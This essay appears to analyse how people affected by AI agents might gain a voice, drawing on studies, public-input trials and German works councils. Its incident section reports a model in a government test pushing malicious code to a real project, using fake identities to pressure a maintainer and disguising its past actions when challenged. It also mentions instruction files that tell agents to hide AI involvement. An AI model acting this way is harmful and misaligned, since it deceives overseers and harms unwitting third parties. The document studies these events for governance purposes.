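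The 7% figure doesn't distinguish firms where staff never wanted a council from firms where the employer stopped them. A count of criminal convictions would miss most obstruction, since employees who fear for their jobs may give up before anyone files a complaint. A better measure would follow attempts to set up a council, including failed ones, from the first meeting and record what the employer did.

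## Observations of deployed agents: what outsiders can do today

People affected by AI agents have no works council, so they depend on what developers and deployers choose to offer them and on what they can do for themselves. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much developers and deployers offer, although both examined documents about agents rather than agents at work. A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows what one outsider received in practice.

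### What public documents about agents cover

For *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) chose 63 public documents about agents for their detail on how agents operate. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

One person then checked each document and recorded whether certain features were clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent. For a way to challenge an agent's action to count, the document had to describe how somebody could object and get a review or a remedy. A feedback form wasn't enough if nothing showed that anyone would review the complaint.

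| Feature | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A pause before a consequential step | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| A way to undo or repair damage | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

(Two rows add up to 62 because the feature did not apply to one document.)

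Nearly half of the documents made it clear that agents affect third parties, but they rarely offered these people notice, standing (a recognised right to complain) or a way to challenge what the agent had done. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general rather than agents specifically.

The type of document explains part of this gap, since a research paper on booking agents has little reason to include an airline's complaints procedure. But the gap is probably real, because among the 17 sources that were not research papers, nine clearly described records of the agent's actions and only one described a way to challenge those actions, though 17 is a small number. The result also depends heavily on how the documents were coded. A more generous reader could have counted 29 documents with some way to challenge an action instead of one,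 and no second person checked the ratings. The study is decent evidence of what people who write about agents pay attention to, but much weaker evidence about deployers, who may have complaints procedures that they describe elsewhere.

Shi and DiFranzo also explain why good records may not help an outsider. Suppose an agent changes a group booking and cancels the ticket of a passenger who never used the agent. The airline may have a complete log, but the passenger may not know that an agent was involved and has no reference number to quote. Shi and DiFranzo think an affected person should see the action that involved them, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

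They warn against simply recording more, because a log of what an agent did also shows what the people around it did. In Germany, a log that identifies the employee behind each request would probably count as monitoring technology, and the works council could insist on limits. The deployer's staff might therefore oppose an outsider's request for detailed logs.

### Instruction files for coding agents

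The instructions that deployers write are closer to actual practice. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied 40,079 files that configure coding agents, mostly with written instructions, from 8,893 software projects on GitHub. They used two language models to find statements matching any of the eight principles in Australia's national AI ethics guidelines, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, and checked samples by hand. About 39% of the files and 62% of the projects had at least one such statement.

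Of the 702 samples the researchers read in detail, 57% named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community. Only 20% named society or users of the finished software. Society and the environment came up almost only under the principle of wellbeing, which 0.6% of all the files addressed.

Even 20% is probably too high for ordinary files. The researchers sampled about equally from each principle, so their sample had a much larger share of text about fairness and wellbeing than a typical file does. Users and society come up most under those two principles.

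The narrow focus may be innocent, since these files are instructions for an agent working on one project. A rule can also protect people it doesn't name. For instance, keeping passwords out of published code protects the software's customers.

A few of the files do help outsiders. One limits agents to ten pull requests a day for each operator, so that human reviewers can keep up. Another requires an agent that reviews code to refer a contributor's disagreement once to the person responsible for that code, rather than argue. The contributor then gets a human decision, which Scott Shambaugh did not get from Rathbun. But only 1.2% of the files, or roughly 480, had any statement about challenging an agent's decisions, and a project can delete such a rule at any time.

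Other files make it harder for outsiders to recognize an agent's work. Of the 15 sampled files that dealt with crediting AI, six told the agent to leave out or remove signs of AI involvement. A maintainer can hardly apply a policy on agents to a contribution that looks human. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow any of these instructions, and earlier tests in which coding agents ignored projects' bans on AI give reason to doubt that they do.

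### What the maintainer got after the July 2026 test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off, to find out what they could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project whose developers had no connection to the test. It also created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

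According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public. The maintainer refused the code. AISI (2026) says the episode caused no real-world harm but was still a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic developed the agent, and AISI both deployed and used it.

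The maintainer had no warning, and the fake identities hid who was behind the code. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI published its report on 4 August, so the maintainer probably learned who was responsible within about ten days.

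That is quick, but it depended on AISI noticing the problem and deciding to report it. Other outsiders have waited longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected, but in this case the notice came at least six months after the incident.

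Shi and DiFranzo propose following an agent's action from the original permission to a possible challenge. Applied to the July incident, this shows how differently the deployer and the maintainer were placed:

| Stage | AISI | The maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | It set the task and knew what the task should cover. | Could not tell who had sent the agent or why |
| Record | It had the transcripts of every run. | Could see what the agent posted in public |
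| A chance to stop it | It could end every run. | Could refuse the code |
| Repair | It worked with GitHub to clean up. | Depended on AISI and GitHub |
| Challenge | It decided how to investigate itself and whom else to involve. | Had no procedure that AISI's report describes |

The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer, a volunteer, was therefore doing part of the safety work for a government test they knew nothing about.

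AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute responded to the incident by pausing its riskiest cybersecurity tests. The institute then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. These changes should protect other maintainers, but AISI chose them itself. Its incident report mentions neither compensation nor a way for the maintainer to ask for it. The maintainer probably lost mainly time and some peace of mind, which would be hard to sue over. The Record notes that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and about what companies must disclose.

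### Being considered is different from having a say

The two best-known published specifications instruct models to consider outsiders. OpenAI's Model Spec is meant to prevent serious harm to them but gives their objections no authority. The 2025 version also instructed models to protect people's privacy and respect creators' rights.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution works in much the same way. Its "principals" are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Under it, Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information, but still care about other people's wellbeing. When negotiating for a user, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should also not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

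The fake identities in the July test clearly conflicted with that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test to find out why this happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

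A model can therefore give the right answer about outsiders and still harm them. OpenAI has a new rule meant to keep models from excusing harm because a situation looks like a test. They should treat side effects as real even then. Training may also help. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the scenario.

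But outsiders would have no say in these rules even if a model followed them perfectly. Suppose software maintainers want every agent to identify itself and to stop contributing when a maintainer tells it to. A model might do both without being required to. If it didn't, the maintainers could not make OpenAI or Anthropic change the rules, explain a refusal or accept a neutral party's ruling. Public consultations let people comment on such rules, but the developer still decides.

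Consideration by a model has the advantage over a formal say of reaching people who have no representative, such as a passer-by who will never join an association or vote for anyone. Its weakness is that the model estimates what the passer-by would want, under rules written by a company that the passer-by doesn't pay.

The law offers outsiders something else, a remedy after the event. Riedl and Desai, who point out that computer science has largely left third parties out of its theory of agents, describe several protections for them in the law on human agents:

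- If you make a deal with an agent without knowing that they represent someone else, you can hold the agent to it.
- If an agent exceeds their authority and you lose money as a result, you can sue the agent.
- If a company gives an employee a grand title and a business card, it may have to honour a contract that the employee had no permission to sign.

The first two protections don't work when the agent is software, because nobody can sue a program. Rathbun represented an operator whom Shambaugh could not identify, and Mythos 5 went beyond the task that AISI had set. A human agent in either position might have been personally liable. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they work for, and suggest that a court might one day hold a developer liable for not training them to.

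Disclosure would have let both maintainers complain to the right person, but the law of agency still gives outsiders no say in what an agent may do.

### Blocking, policies, complaints, lawsuits and publicity

Outsiders have found several informal ways to protect themselves, with mixed results:

| Means | What it has achieved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a contribution | Maintainers kept out the code from Rathbun and Mythos 5. | Somebody has to review every contribution. |
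| Blocking access | GitHub projects can turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators. | It also shuts out helpful strangers. |
| Project policies | Some projects cap what agents may submit or require human review. | Agents and their operators may ignore the rules. |
| Complaints | GitHub helped remove what Mythos 5 had left behind. | A platform can't change the agent's instructions. |
| Lawsuits | Amazon won an order against Perplexity's shopping agent, but an appeals court lifted it. | They are expensive and need a known defendant. |
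| Publicity | Rathbun's operator came forward after the case became public. | Most incidents don't interest the press. |

Refusal is the most reliable of these and the closest to a veto, but it only controls what enters the maintainer's own project. It did not stop Rathbun from publishing the attack on Shambaugh, and Mythos 5 responded to resistance by pressuring the maintainer more.

Reviewing agents' pull requests also takes a lot of time. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to review each one and the project limits each operator to ten a day. An operator who reaches the limit creates more than three hours of work a day, and three such operators create ten hours. The limit helps with a single careless operator, but handling many would require a limit on the total, which would probably also turn away some good contributions.

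The one successful complaint in the table came from the deployer. AISI reported its own agent to GitHub, with complete records of what the agent had done, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. An outsider can report a suspicious account to GitHub, but can show only what the account did in public. If the operator is anonymous, the platform may close the account without anyone finding out who ran it, and the operator can open another. A regulator has more power, as in the Norwegian call-centre case, but only over illegal conduct. An unwanted code change or a rude blog post usually breaks no law.

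Lawsuits have mainly been an option for large companies. Amazon knew whom to sue and could afford to, but it still lost its order on appeal. Smaller businesses often can't bring a case at all. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. The restaurant loses money if nobody turns up, but it may not know who sent the bot. It also might not want to ban all bots, because some could be booking for real customers.

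Publicity can reach people whom a complaint would not. Forkast reports that after AISI disclosed the July incident, US congressman Ted Lieu said the findings made it more urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which he sponsors with Nathaniel Moran. But publicity doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined the magazine's requests for an interview.

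Journalists also focus on unusual cases, such as an AI agent that insults a programmer or invents people to support its code. A maintainer who spends every Sunday rejecting clumsy pull requests from agents probably has the more common problem, but few newspapers would report it.

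## Trials of public input into the rules of AI models

A few developers have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans and also trained a model on their answers. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

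### From votes to a written constitution

For the trial described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

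Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants then added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

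The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. An agent with an email account can report it, so people would probably want to vote on that statement today.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The final list favored statements with support in both groups over those with the most support overall. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. If everyone in the larger group agreed but only half of the smaller one did, the statement scored 0.5, although more than 80% of all participants supported it. This made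 it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off. They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

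### How the public's model compared

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, the written rules used in training. The method, Constitutional AI, first trains a model on answers it has revised to fit these rules. An AI then judges further answers by the same rules, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often, while Anthropic's mostly discouraged bad behaviour.

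The models were almost equally capable. The public's model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test and 85.6% on a school maths test, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. The models also differed slightly on harmlessness, but the paper labels the scores "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

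Some of their answers differed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public's model declined more often on questions of political opinion. As a result, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning. This fits the rules it was trained on, because the American participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their opinions.

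None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The trial is good evidence that ordinary people can write rules without making a model less capable, but weaker evidence that their votes controlled what the model did. Participants also voted on each rule separately and never said which should take priority when two conflicted. This omission matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent often has to choose between finishing its user's task and respecting someone else's objection.

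### What Anthropic did with the result

In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the trial, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company replaced its simple list of principles in January 2026. The new constitution is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

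A long document that includes its reasoning may well produce better behaviour, but it is much harder to vote on. Participants can agree or disagree with "AI should be respectful", but they have no obvious way to do that with several pages of argument. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, argues that the new constitution is so comprehensive that it appears to settle questions the public should still be debating. The essay also notes that the document explicitly makes Anthropic the decision-maker.

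The research survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that efforts to make alignment more democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although large AI companies have clearly explored them. The result of one principle out of 95 ideas is fairly consistent with that conclusion.

### OpenAI's ranking exercise

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI selected prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree and produced four answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers for between 5 and 20 prompts.

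OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by giving the document to a reasoning model and telling it to rank the same answers according to the Spec. The rankings from this "Model Spec Ranker" matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. That figure probably counts pairs of answers, in which case two random rankings would match 50% of the time. The figure may also overstate public support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model's rankings might match people's even where the text of the Spec doesn't support them.

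Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read people's rankings and explanations and drafted new wording. In the other, a reasoning model drafted the wording and checked whether it brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the first method would not work with many more participants.

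OpenAI's internal review then decided what to do with the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI services company, describes three outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever party or politician it concerns. | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule. |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups. | Refused | Campaigns could use it to target individuals on a large scale. |
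| Allow erotica for consenting adults. | Deferred | It needed more research and better safeguards. |

The adopted change clarified existing policy without changing the principle behind it. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of instructions. This disadvantages outsiders, who most need changes to the high-ranking rules.

However, the refusal of tailored political content probably protected outsiders. Participants judged each answer much as the person requesting it would, and a campaign worker would find a tailored message more useful. The harm would fall on the voters who received thousands of such messages. OpenAI points out that its study collected individual preferences on specific prompts and people did not necessarily consider wider effects on society. Under its *Political campaigning restrictions*, OpenAI still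 forbids campaign messages aimed at individuals or segments of voters, even if a person checks them first.

In this case the company overruled the public for the benefit of third parties. It could also use that power against third parties, who would have no more right to object than the participants had.

### Six companies ask about AI agents

The most informative later trial was about AI agents. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum run by Stanford University with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the method, which gives participants time to learn about a subject before researchers record their views. Participants received briefing materials, put questions to experts and talked in small groups online. Academics and non-profit organisations had checked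 the materials for balance.

Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

The organisers mostly asked about people as users. One of the two guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" The safeguards reflect this focus. Asking the user to approve an agent's action does little for anyone else the action affects. If Rathbun had shown its operator the attack on Scott Shambaugh and the operator had approved it, Shambaugh would have been no better off.

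But participants also consistently said that people should know when they are dealing with an agent, which helps outsiders at least as much as users. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in one of Meta's own forums found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a user's real-life relationships if the other person knew about it. Members of the public can evidently take an outsider's side when asked about outsiders.

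Neither Stanford nor Meta says the companies must adopt any of the findings or explain why they have not. Stanford announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies. It also held an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and experts that July, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*.

A public body has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In Snohomish County, Washington, randomly selected residents wrote guidelines for the local government's use of AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the county council will decide whether to follow them. Unlike the participants in the companies' trials, the residents can vote the council members out of office.

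### What participants could insist on

| Question | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's ranking exercise | Stanford's forum on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | The organisers chose the task and first statements, and participants added more. | OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the answers. | The organisers chose the questions and prepared the briefing. |
| Did the developer owe a reasoned reply? | No | No, but OpenAI published some reasons. | No |
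| Could participants block a rule? | Only in the research model | No | No |
| Did the organisers repeat it? | The trial had one round of voting. | OpenAI ran pilots before it. | They announced a second forum. |

Participants in the trials could only give their views. They did not even have a right to be consulted, because the companies could have chosen not to ask them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) call this tokenism, following the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein, whose "ladder" of citizen participation uses that term for consultation without binding power. They accept that such input can still be useful, for instance by showing where a model's behaviour conflicts with its stated values, as long as nobody confuses it with authority over the rules.

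Participants had the most control in Anthropic's trial, where they chose the content of a whole constitution by vote. But the constitution was for a research model, so Anthropic risked very little by accepting the result.

OpenAI came closest to giving a reasoned reply, but it explained its decisions only in general terms and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. A works council would normally see the wording of an agreement before signing it.

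OpenAI's exercise may also be part of a series. OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it published its revised Model Spec in February 2025, and in March 2026 it said it was investing in collective alignment. OpenAI did not promise another round in either statement. Repetition is important because developers keep revising their rules, and people who comment only once can't object when a later version drops what they asked for.

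### A rule that 99% of people would support

Even a binding vote could fail to protect outsiders if the voters were a sample of the general public. In a made-up example, ten people in a population of 1,000 maintain free software, and the public votes on whether agents may send them code changes without asking. Allowing this would save each of the other 990 people two minutes a week, because the software they use gets fixed a bit sooner, but it would add five hours of reviewing to each maintainer's week.

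The 990 people save 33 hours in total and the ten maintainers lose 50, so the rule does more harm than good. If everyone votes in their own interest, the rule still passes by 990 votes to 10. A perfectly representative sample would give the same result, because 99% of its members would be people who save time.

The scoring method in Anthropic's trial would not help the ten maintainers, because it protects groups that Polis can detect from their votes, and ten people would be unlikely to form their own group. If the maintainers were spread evenly over the two large groups, 99% of each group would agree and the rule would score 0.98, far above the cut-off of 0.723. If all ten were in the smaller group, the rule would still score about 0.97. The score would fall to zero only if Polis treated the maintainers as a third group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind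 of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose also govern the rest.

Small panels may also include no one from the affected group to explain how a rule burdens them. A random panel of 50 people from this population would have about a 60% chance of including no maintainer. Stanford's forum would have included about five, each of whom might have been in a different discussion group.

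Real voters are not this selfish. The Americans in Anthropic's trial supported a rule on accessibility for people with disabilities, though most would not have needed it. But the rule placed almost no burden on those who didn't need it, and its benefit was easy to imagine, whereas few people know what it is like to review pull requests from agents. Huang and colleagues point out that those who suffer most from a technology are well placed to recognise its harms, yet they screened out people with no knowledge of generative AI, whom an agent could still affect.

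Better voting rules could give minorities more influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the method in Anthropic's trial for offering no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution like an election with several winners, where the candidates are values. Some systems for such elections guarantee a united minority a share of the winners in proportion to its size. If the constitution had 95 places, a group of about 1% of voters could expect to fill roughly one. The maintainers might use theirs for a rule that agents must identify themselves, but that would not stop the majority from adopting the rule that takes up five hours of the maintainers' time each week.

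Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording the losing side's wording in the constitution. The maintainers would have to show that the disagreement persisted after an informed discussion, that it belonged to a group rather than a few individuals, and that it was about values rather than facts. The losing side's version would then appear beside the majority's with equal standing, and a later review could promote it. This would make it easy to see whether the same group lost every time, but until then the model might still follow the majority's version by default.

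Letting only the maintainers vote would cause the opposite problem. Suppose the rule took three hours a week from each of them instead of five. They would lose 30 hours in total and everyone else would save 33, so the rule would do slightly more good than harm, but the maintainers would reject it ten to none. Works councils have a similar bias when they protect the jobs of the people who elect them at the expense of people looking for work.

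### Random samples and organised interests

The best argument for asking the general public is that an organized group can't easily dominate a random sample. Suppose an industry group has 1,000 supporters in a population of 100,000. If 60% of them replied to an open consultation, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, they would send 600 of the 1,095 replies and appear to be the majority. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten of them.

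Organisers can't force people to take part. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure for citizens' assemblies, in which organisers invite a random sample and then hold a lottery among those who accept. If 60% of the group's supporters accept and only 5% of other people do, the supporters will make up about 11% of the lottery pool. They would get five or six seats on a panel of 50 instead of the usual one or none, which is too many but far from a majority.

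Random selection would also have made Siemens's methods harder to use. The company spent years building up a friendly employee association to compete in council elections. When a lottery chooses the panel, nobody knows in advance which future members to finance, and members who serve for a few days don't depend on anyone for re-election.

A lottery treats a lobby and a group of affected people the same way. If lobbyists and software maintainers each make up 1% of the population, each group will get about the same number of seats. The rule that keeps the lobby out therefore also gives the maintainers only a small share.

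Beltoft and colleagues tested how much manipulation a committee could withstand when some of its members were chosen at random. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens proposed rules for a model and a committee of 50 voted on them. Half the seats went to the developer and half to randomly chosen citizens. Some citizens were hostile and tried to get harmful rules adopted. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of the citizens were hostile.

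When three-quarters or more of the citizens in the simulation were hostile, a committee with no developer seats typically adopted almost nothing but harmful rules, while one with 75% developer seats stayed safe. This apparent robustness depends on all 25 of the developer's members being honest, since an honest majority will naturally produce good results. In the German scandals, however, the employer did the capturing, and a developer would be in the employer's position here. The simulation therefore leaves out the kind of capture that outsiders have most reason to worry about.

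It also shows how a committee could become a bottleneck. Hostile citizens could overload it by disputing every rule they reviewed, including harmless ones. But even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were waiting at the end, because the committee could handle only 20 per round. A body that reviewed rules for several developers would need more capacity or a way to separate out the minor cases.

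A developer that writes a panel's questions can influence the panel without having seats on it. A lobby would have struggled to fill OpenAI's sample with its supporters, but OpenAI chose every prompt. A software maintainer among the 1,000 participants could have ranked answers about politics or erotica, but could not have added a prompt about unwanted code changes.

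## Proposals for representing outsiders, tested against the evidence

A random panel of the public will usually include few of the people an agent burdens most, so those people may need their own representatives. Any such scheme has to settle seven questions. German works councils answer nearly all of them, but most of their answers depend on having one employer and one payroll.

| Question | Works councils in Germany | Difficulty for outsiders |
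|---|---|---|
| Who counts as affected? | Employees of the workplace | Nobody has a list, and each agent affects different people. |
| Who represents them, and who pays? | A council that employees elect and the employer pays for | Somebody has to organise the election, and the deployer may be anonymous. |
| Which rules can they reach? | The employer's use of the software | Only a developer's high-ranking rule protects outsiders from the deployer. |
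| What triggers the right? | Technology suitable for monitoring | Almost any agent with internet access can affect strangers. |
| What is the deadline? | None | Some developers release a new model every few months. |
| Who settles disputes? | A conciliation board | The two sides may live in different countries. |
| Who checks compliance? | The council, with help from the labour court | The deployer keeps the records. |

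The answers affect each other. If only software maintainers count as affected, it is possible to list the voters and hold an election, but a person whom an agent insults in a blog post gets nothing. If everybody counts, an election is impossible, and the right can only be something a person can use alone, such as a complaint. A strong right also needs a tighter deadline than a weak one, because a developer has to wait for someone who holds a veto but can go ahead without an adviser who is slow to respond.

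### A seat where the standards are made

Shared protocols, as well as developers and deployers, set rules for how AI agents behave. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, defines how agents connect to outside services, including what counts as a tool they may use. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) examines who controls the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change and read the notes of the maintainers' meetings. But a board of top-tier paying members decides the budget, strategic investments and membership criteria. These members are AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Organisations that represent users or the public have no formal standing, and there is no procedure for contesting a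 decision about the protocol.

Gamba and colleagues compare this with four older technologies, including ad blockers and spam filters. Volunteers used to decide what ad blockers removed, through public lists that anyone could copy and change. In 2017 an industry coalition co-founded by Google published standards for acceptable adverts, and from 2019 Google's Chrome enforced them. Large email providers took over spam filtering from volunteers in a similar way. Much less spam reached inboxes, but a small sender whose messages are filtered out now has little chance of finding out why or disputing the criteria.

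Gamba and colleagues derive three conditions from these cases under which affected groups keep their influence. The groups can observe what the technology does without the company's help, they have infrastructure the company doesn't control, and the body that sets the rules has a formal procedure for challenging those rules. Four cases can't prove this, and the spam case doesn't show whether inboxes could have become cleaner without the loss of influence.

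Gamba and colleagues propose formal standing for user and public-interest representatives, plus a way to challenge protocol decisions that harm users. That wording would leave out Scott Shambaugh, because Rathbun harmed him but he wasn't its user. Adding "or other people" would include him, but somebody would then have to decide between users and outsiders. Gamba and colleagues say they have not addressed how to settle conflicts even among users.

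Winning a rule may also achieve less than it seems. EU law brought into public view how online investment services assess each client's attitude to risk, but the services kept much of their freedom by choosing the questions and the default funds. A developer could keep similar freedom under a limit of ten submissions a day by counting each account separately and letting operators open several.

### A right of access for users' agents

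Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, start from the opposite worry, that websites have too much power to keep agents out. They propose three principles:

- **Delegation:** A person who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead.
- **Transparency:** Agents identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and platforms disclose which agents they block and why.
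- **Proportional restriction:** A platform may limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm. The limit has to work, be the mildest one that does, and cost no more than it gains.

Pattison and colleagues' closest example to software maintenance is TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that began editing Wikipedia in March 2026. Volunteers quickly flagged it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. They accept the ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers.

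But their principles put the burden of proof on the volunteer maintainers. Anyone may offer a change to matplotlib, so under the delegation principle anyone may presumably offer one through an agent. The maintainers need evidence of harm before they can refuse agents in general. Past incidents, safety tests and audits all count as evidence, but volunteers are unlikely to have tests or audits. German works councils have much less to prove, because they only have to show that software is suitable for monitoring.

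The transparency principle also has a gap on sites that people can use anonymously. There, an agent would by default only have to say that somebody had authorised it, so Shambaugh would still not have known whom to complain to. A platform could close this gap by keeping the operator's name on file and forwarding complaints to them.

Some proposals give non-users a right of their own. Under Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme's bond scheme, affected people authorise an agent before it runs. Shi and DiFranzo want affected people to have notice and a recognised right to complain. Anyone drafting such a right has to specify whether "affected" includes companies.

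### When the affected third party is Amazon

Amazon did not build, deploy or instruct Perplexity's shopping agent, so, like Shambaugh, it was an affected third party. If every affected third party had a veto, Amazon could have blocked the agent without the court order that it lost on appeal.

Platforms may have some good reasons for blocking agents. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question can cause 20 times as much traffic as a human. But an agent that compares prices makes it harder for a shop to steer its customers, and Gamba and colleagues cite an audit that found Amazon's recommendations favour its own products. Amazon already has a seat on the foundation's board through AWS. A right meant for people like Shambaugh could therefore strengthen a company that already has plenty of influence over agents.

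The test of proportional restriction is a decent way to separate good reasons from pretexts. Suppose a shop wants to ban agents because they overload its servers. A total ban fails the test, because a limit on requests per minute would solve the problem. If the shop lets its own agent make unlimited requests, it was probably not worried about the servers. A maintainer's request for a cap on agents' submissions passes easily, because reviewing them takes hours of unpaid work and a cap is milder than a ban.

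A scheme could also reserve the veto for people who bear the harm personally, while companies could still complain or sue. That would exclude Amazon, but also a family restaurant that loses money to booking bots, so small businesses would need an exception. Large companies might still influence the veto through employees who serve as representatives, since many software maintainers work for technology firms. Limiting how many representatives can share an employer would help.

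### When American agencies negotiated with affected groups

Workers share an employer, but the people affected by pollution or pesticides are scattered, so environmental regulation is a useful second comparison. A US agency normally drafts a regulation itself, publishes the draft and invites comments from anyone. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first forms a committee, usually of no more than 25 people, from companies, trade associations, citizens' groups and its own staff. The committee tries to agree on a draft, and then the usual comment period follows.

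*In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) describes the design that the lawyer Philip Harter proposed for these talks. An impartial mediator would run them, and any result would need every participant's consent unless they agreed otherwise. The agency could also explain what it would probably do if the talks failed.

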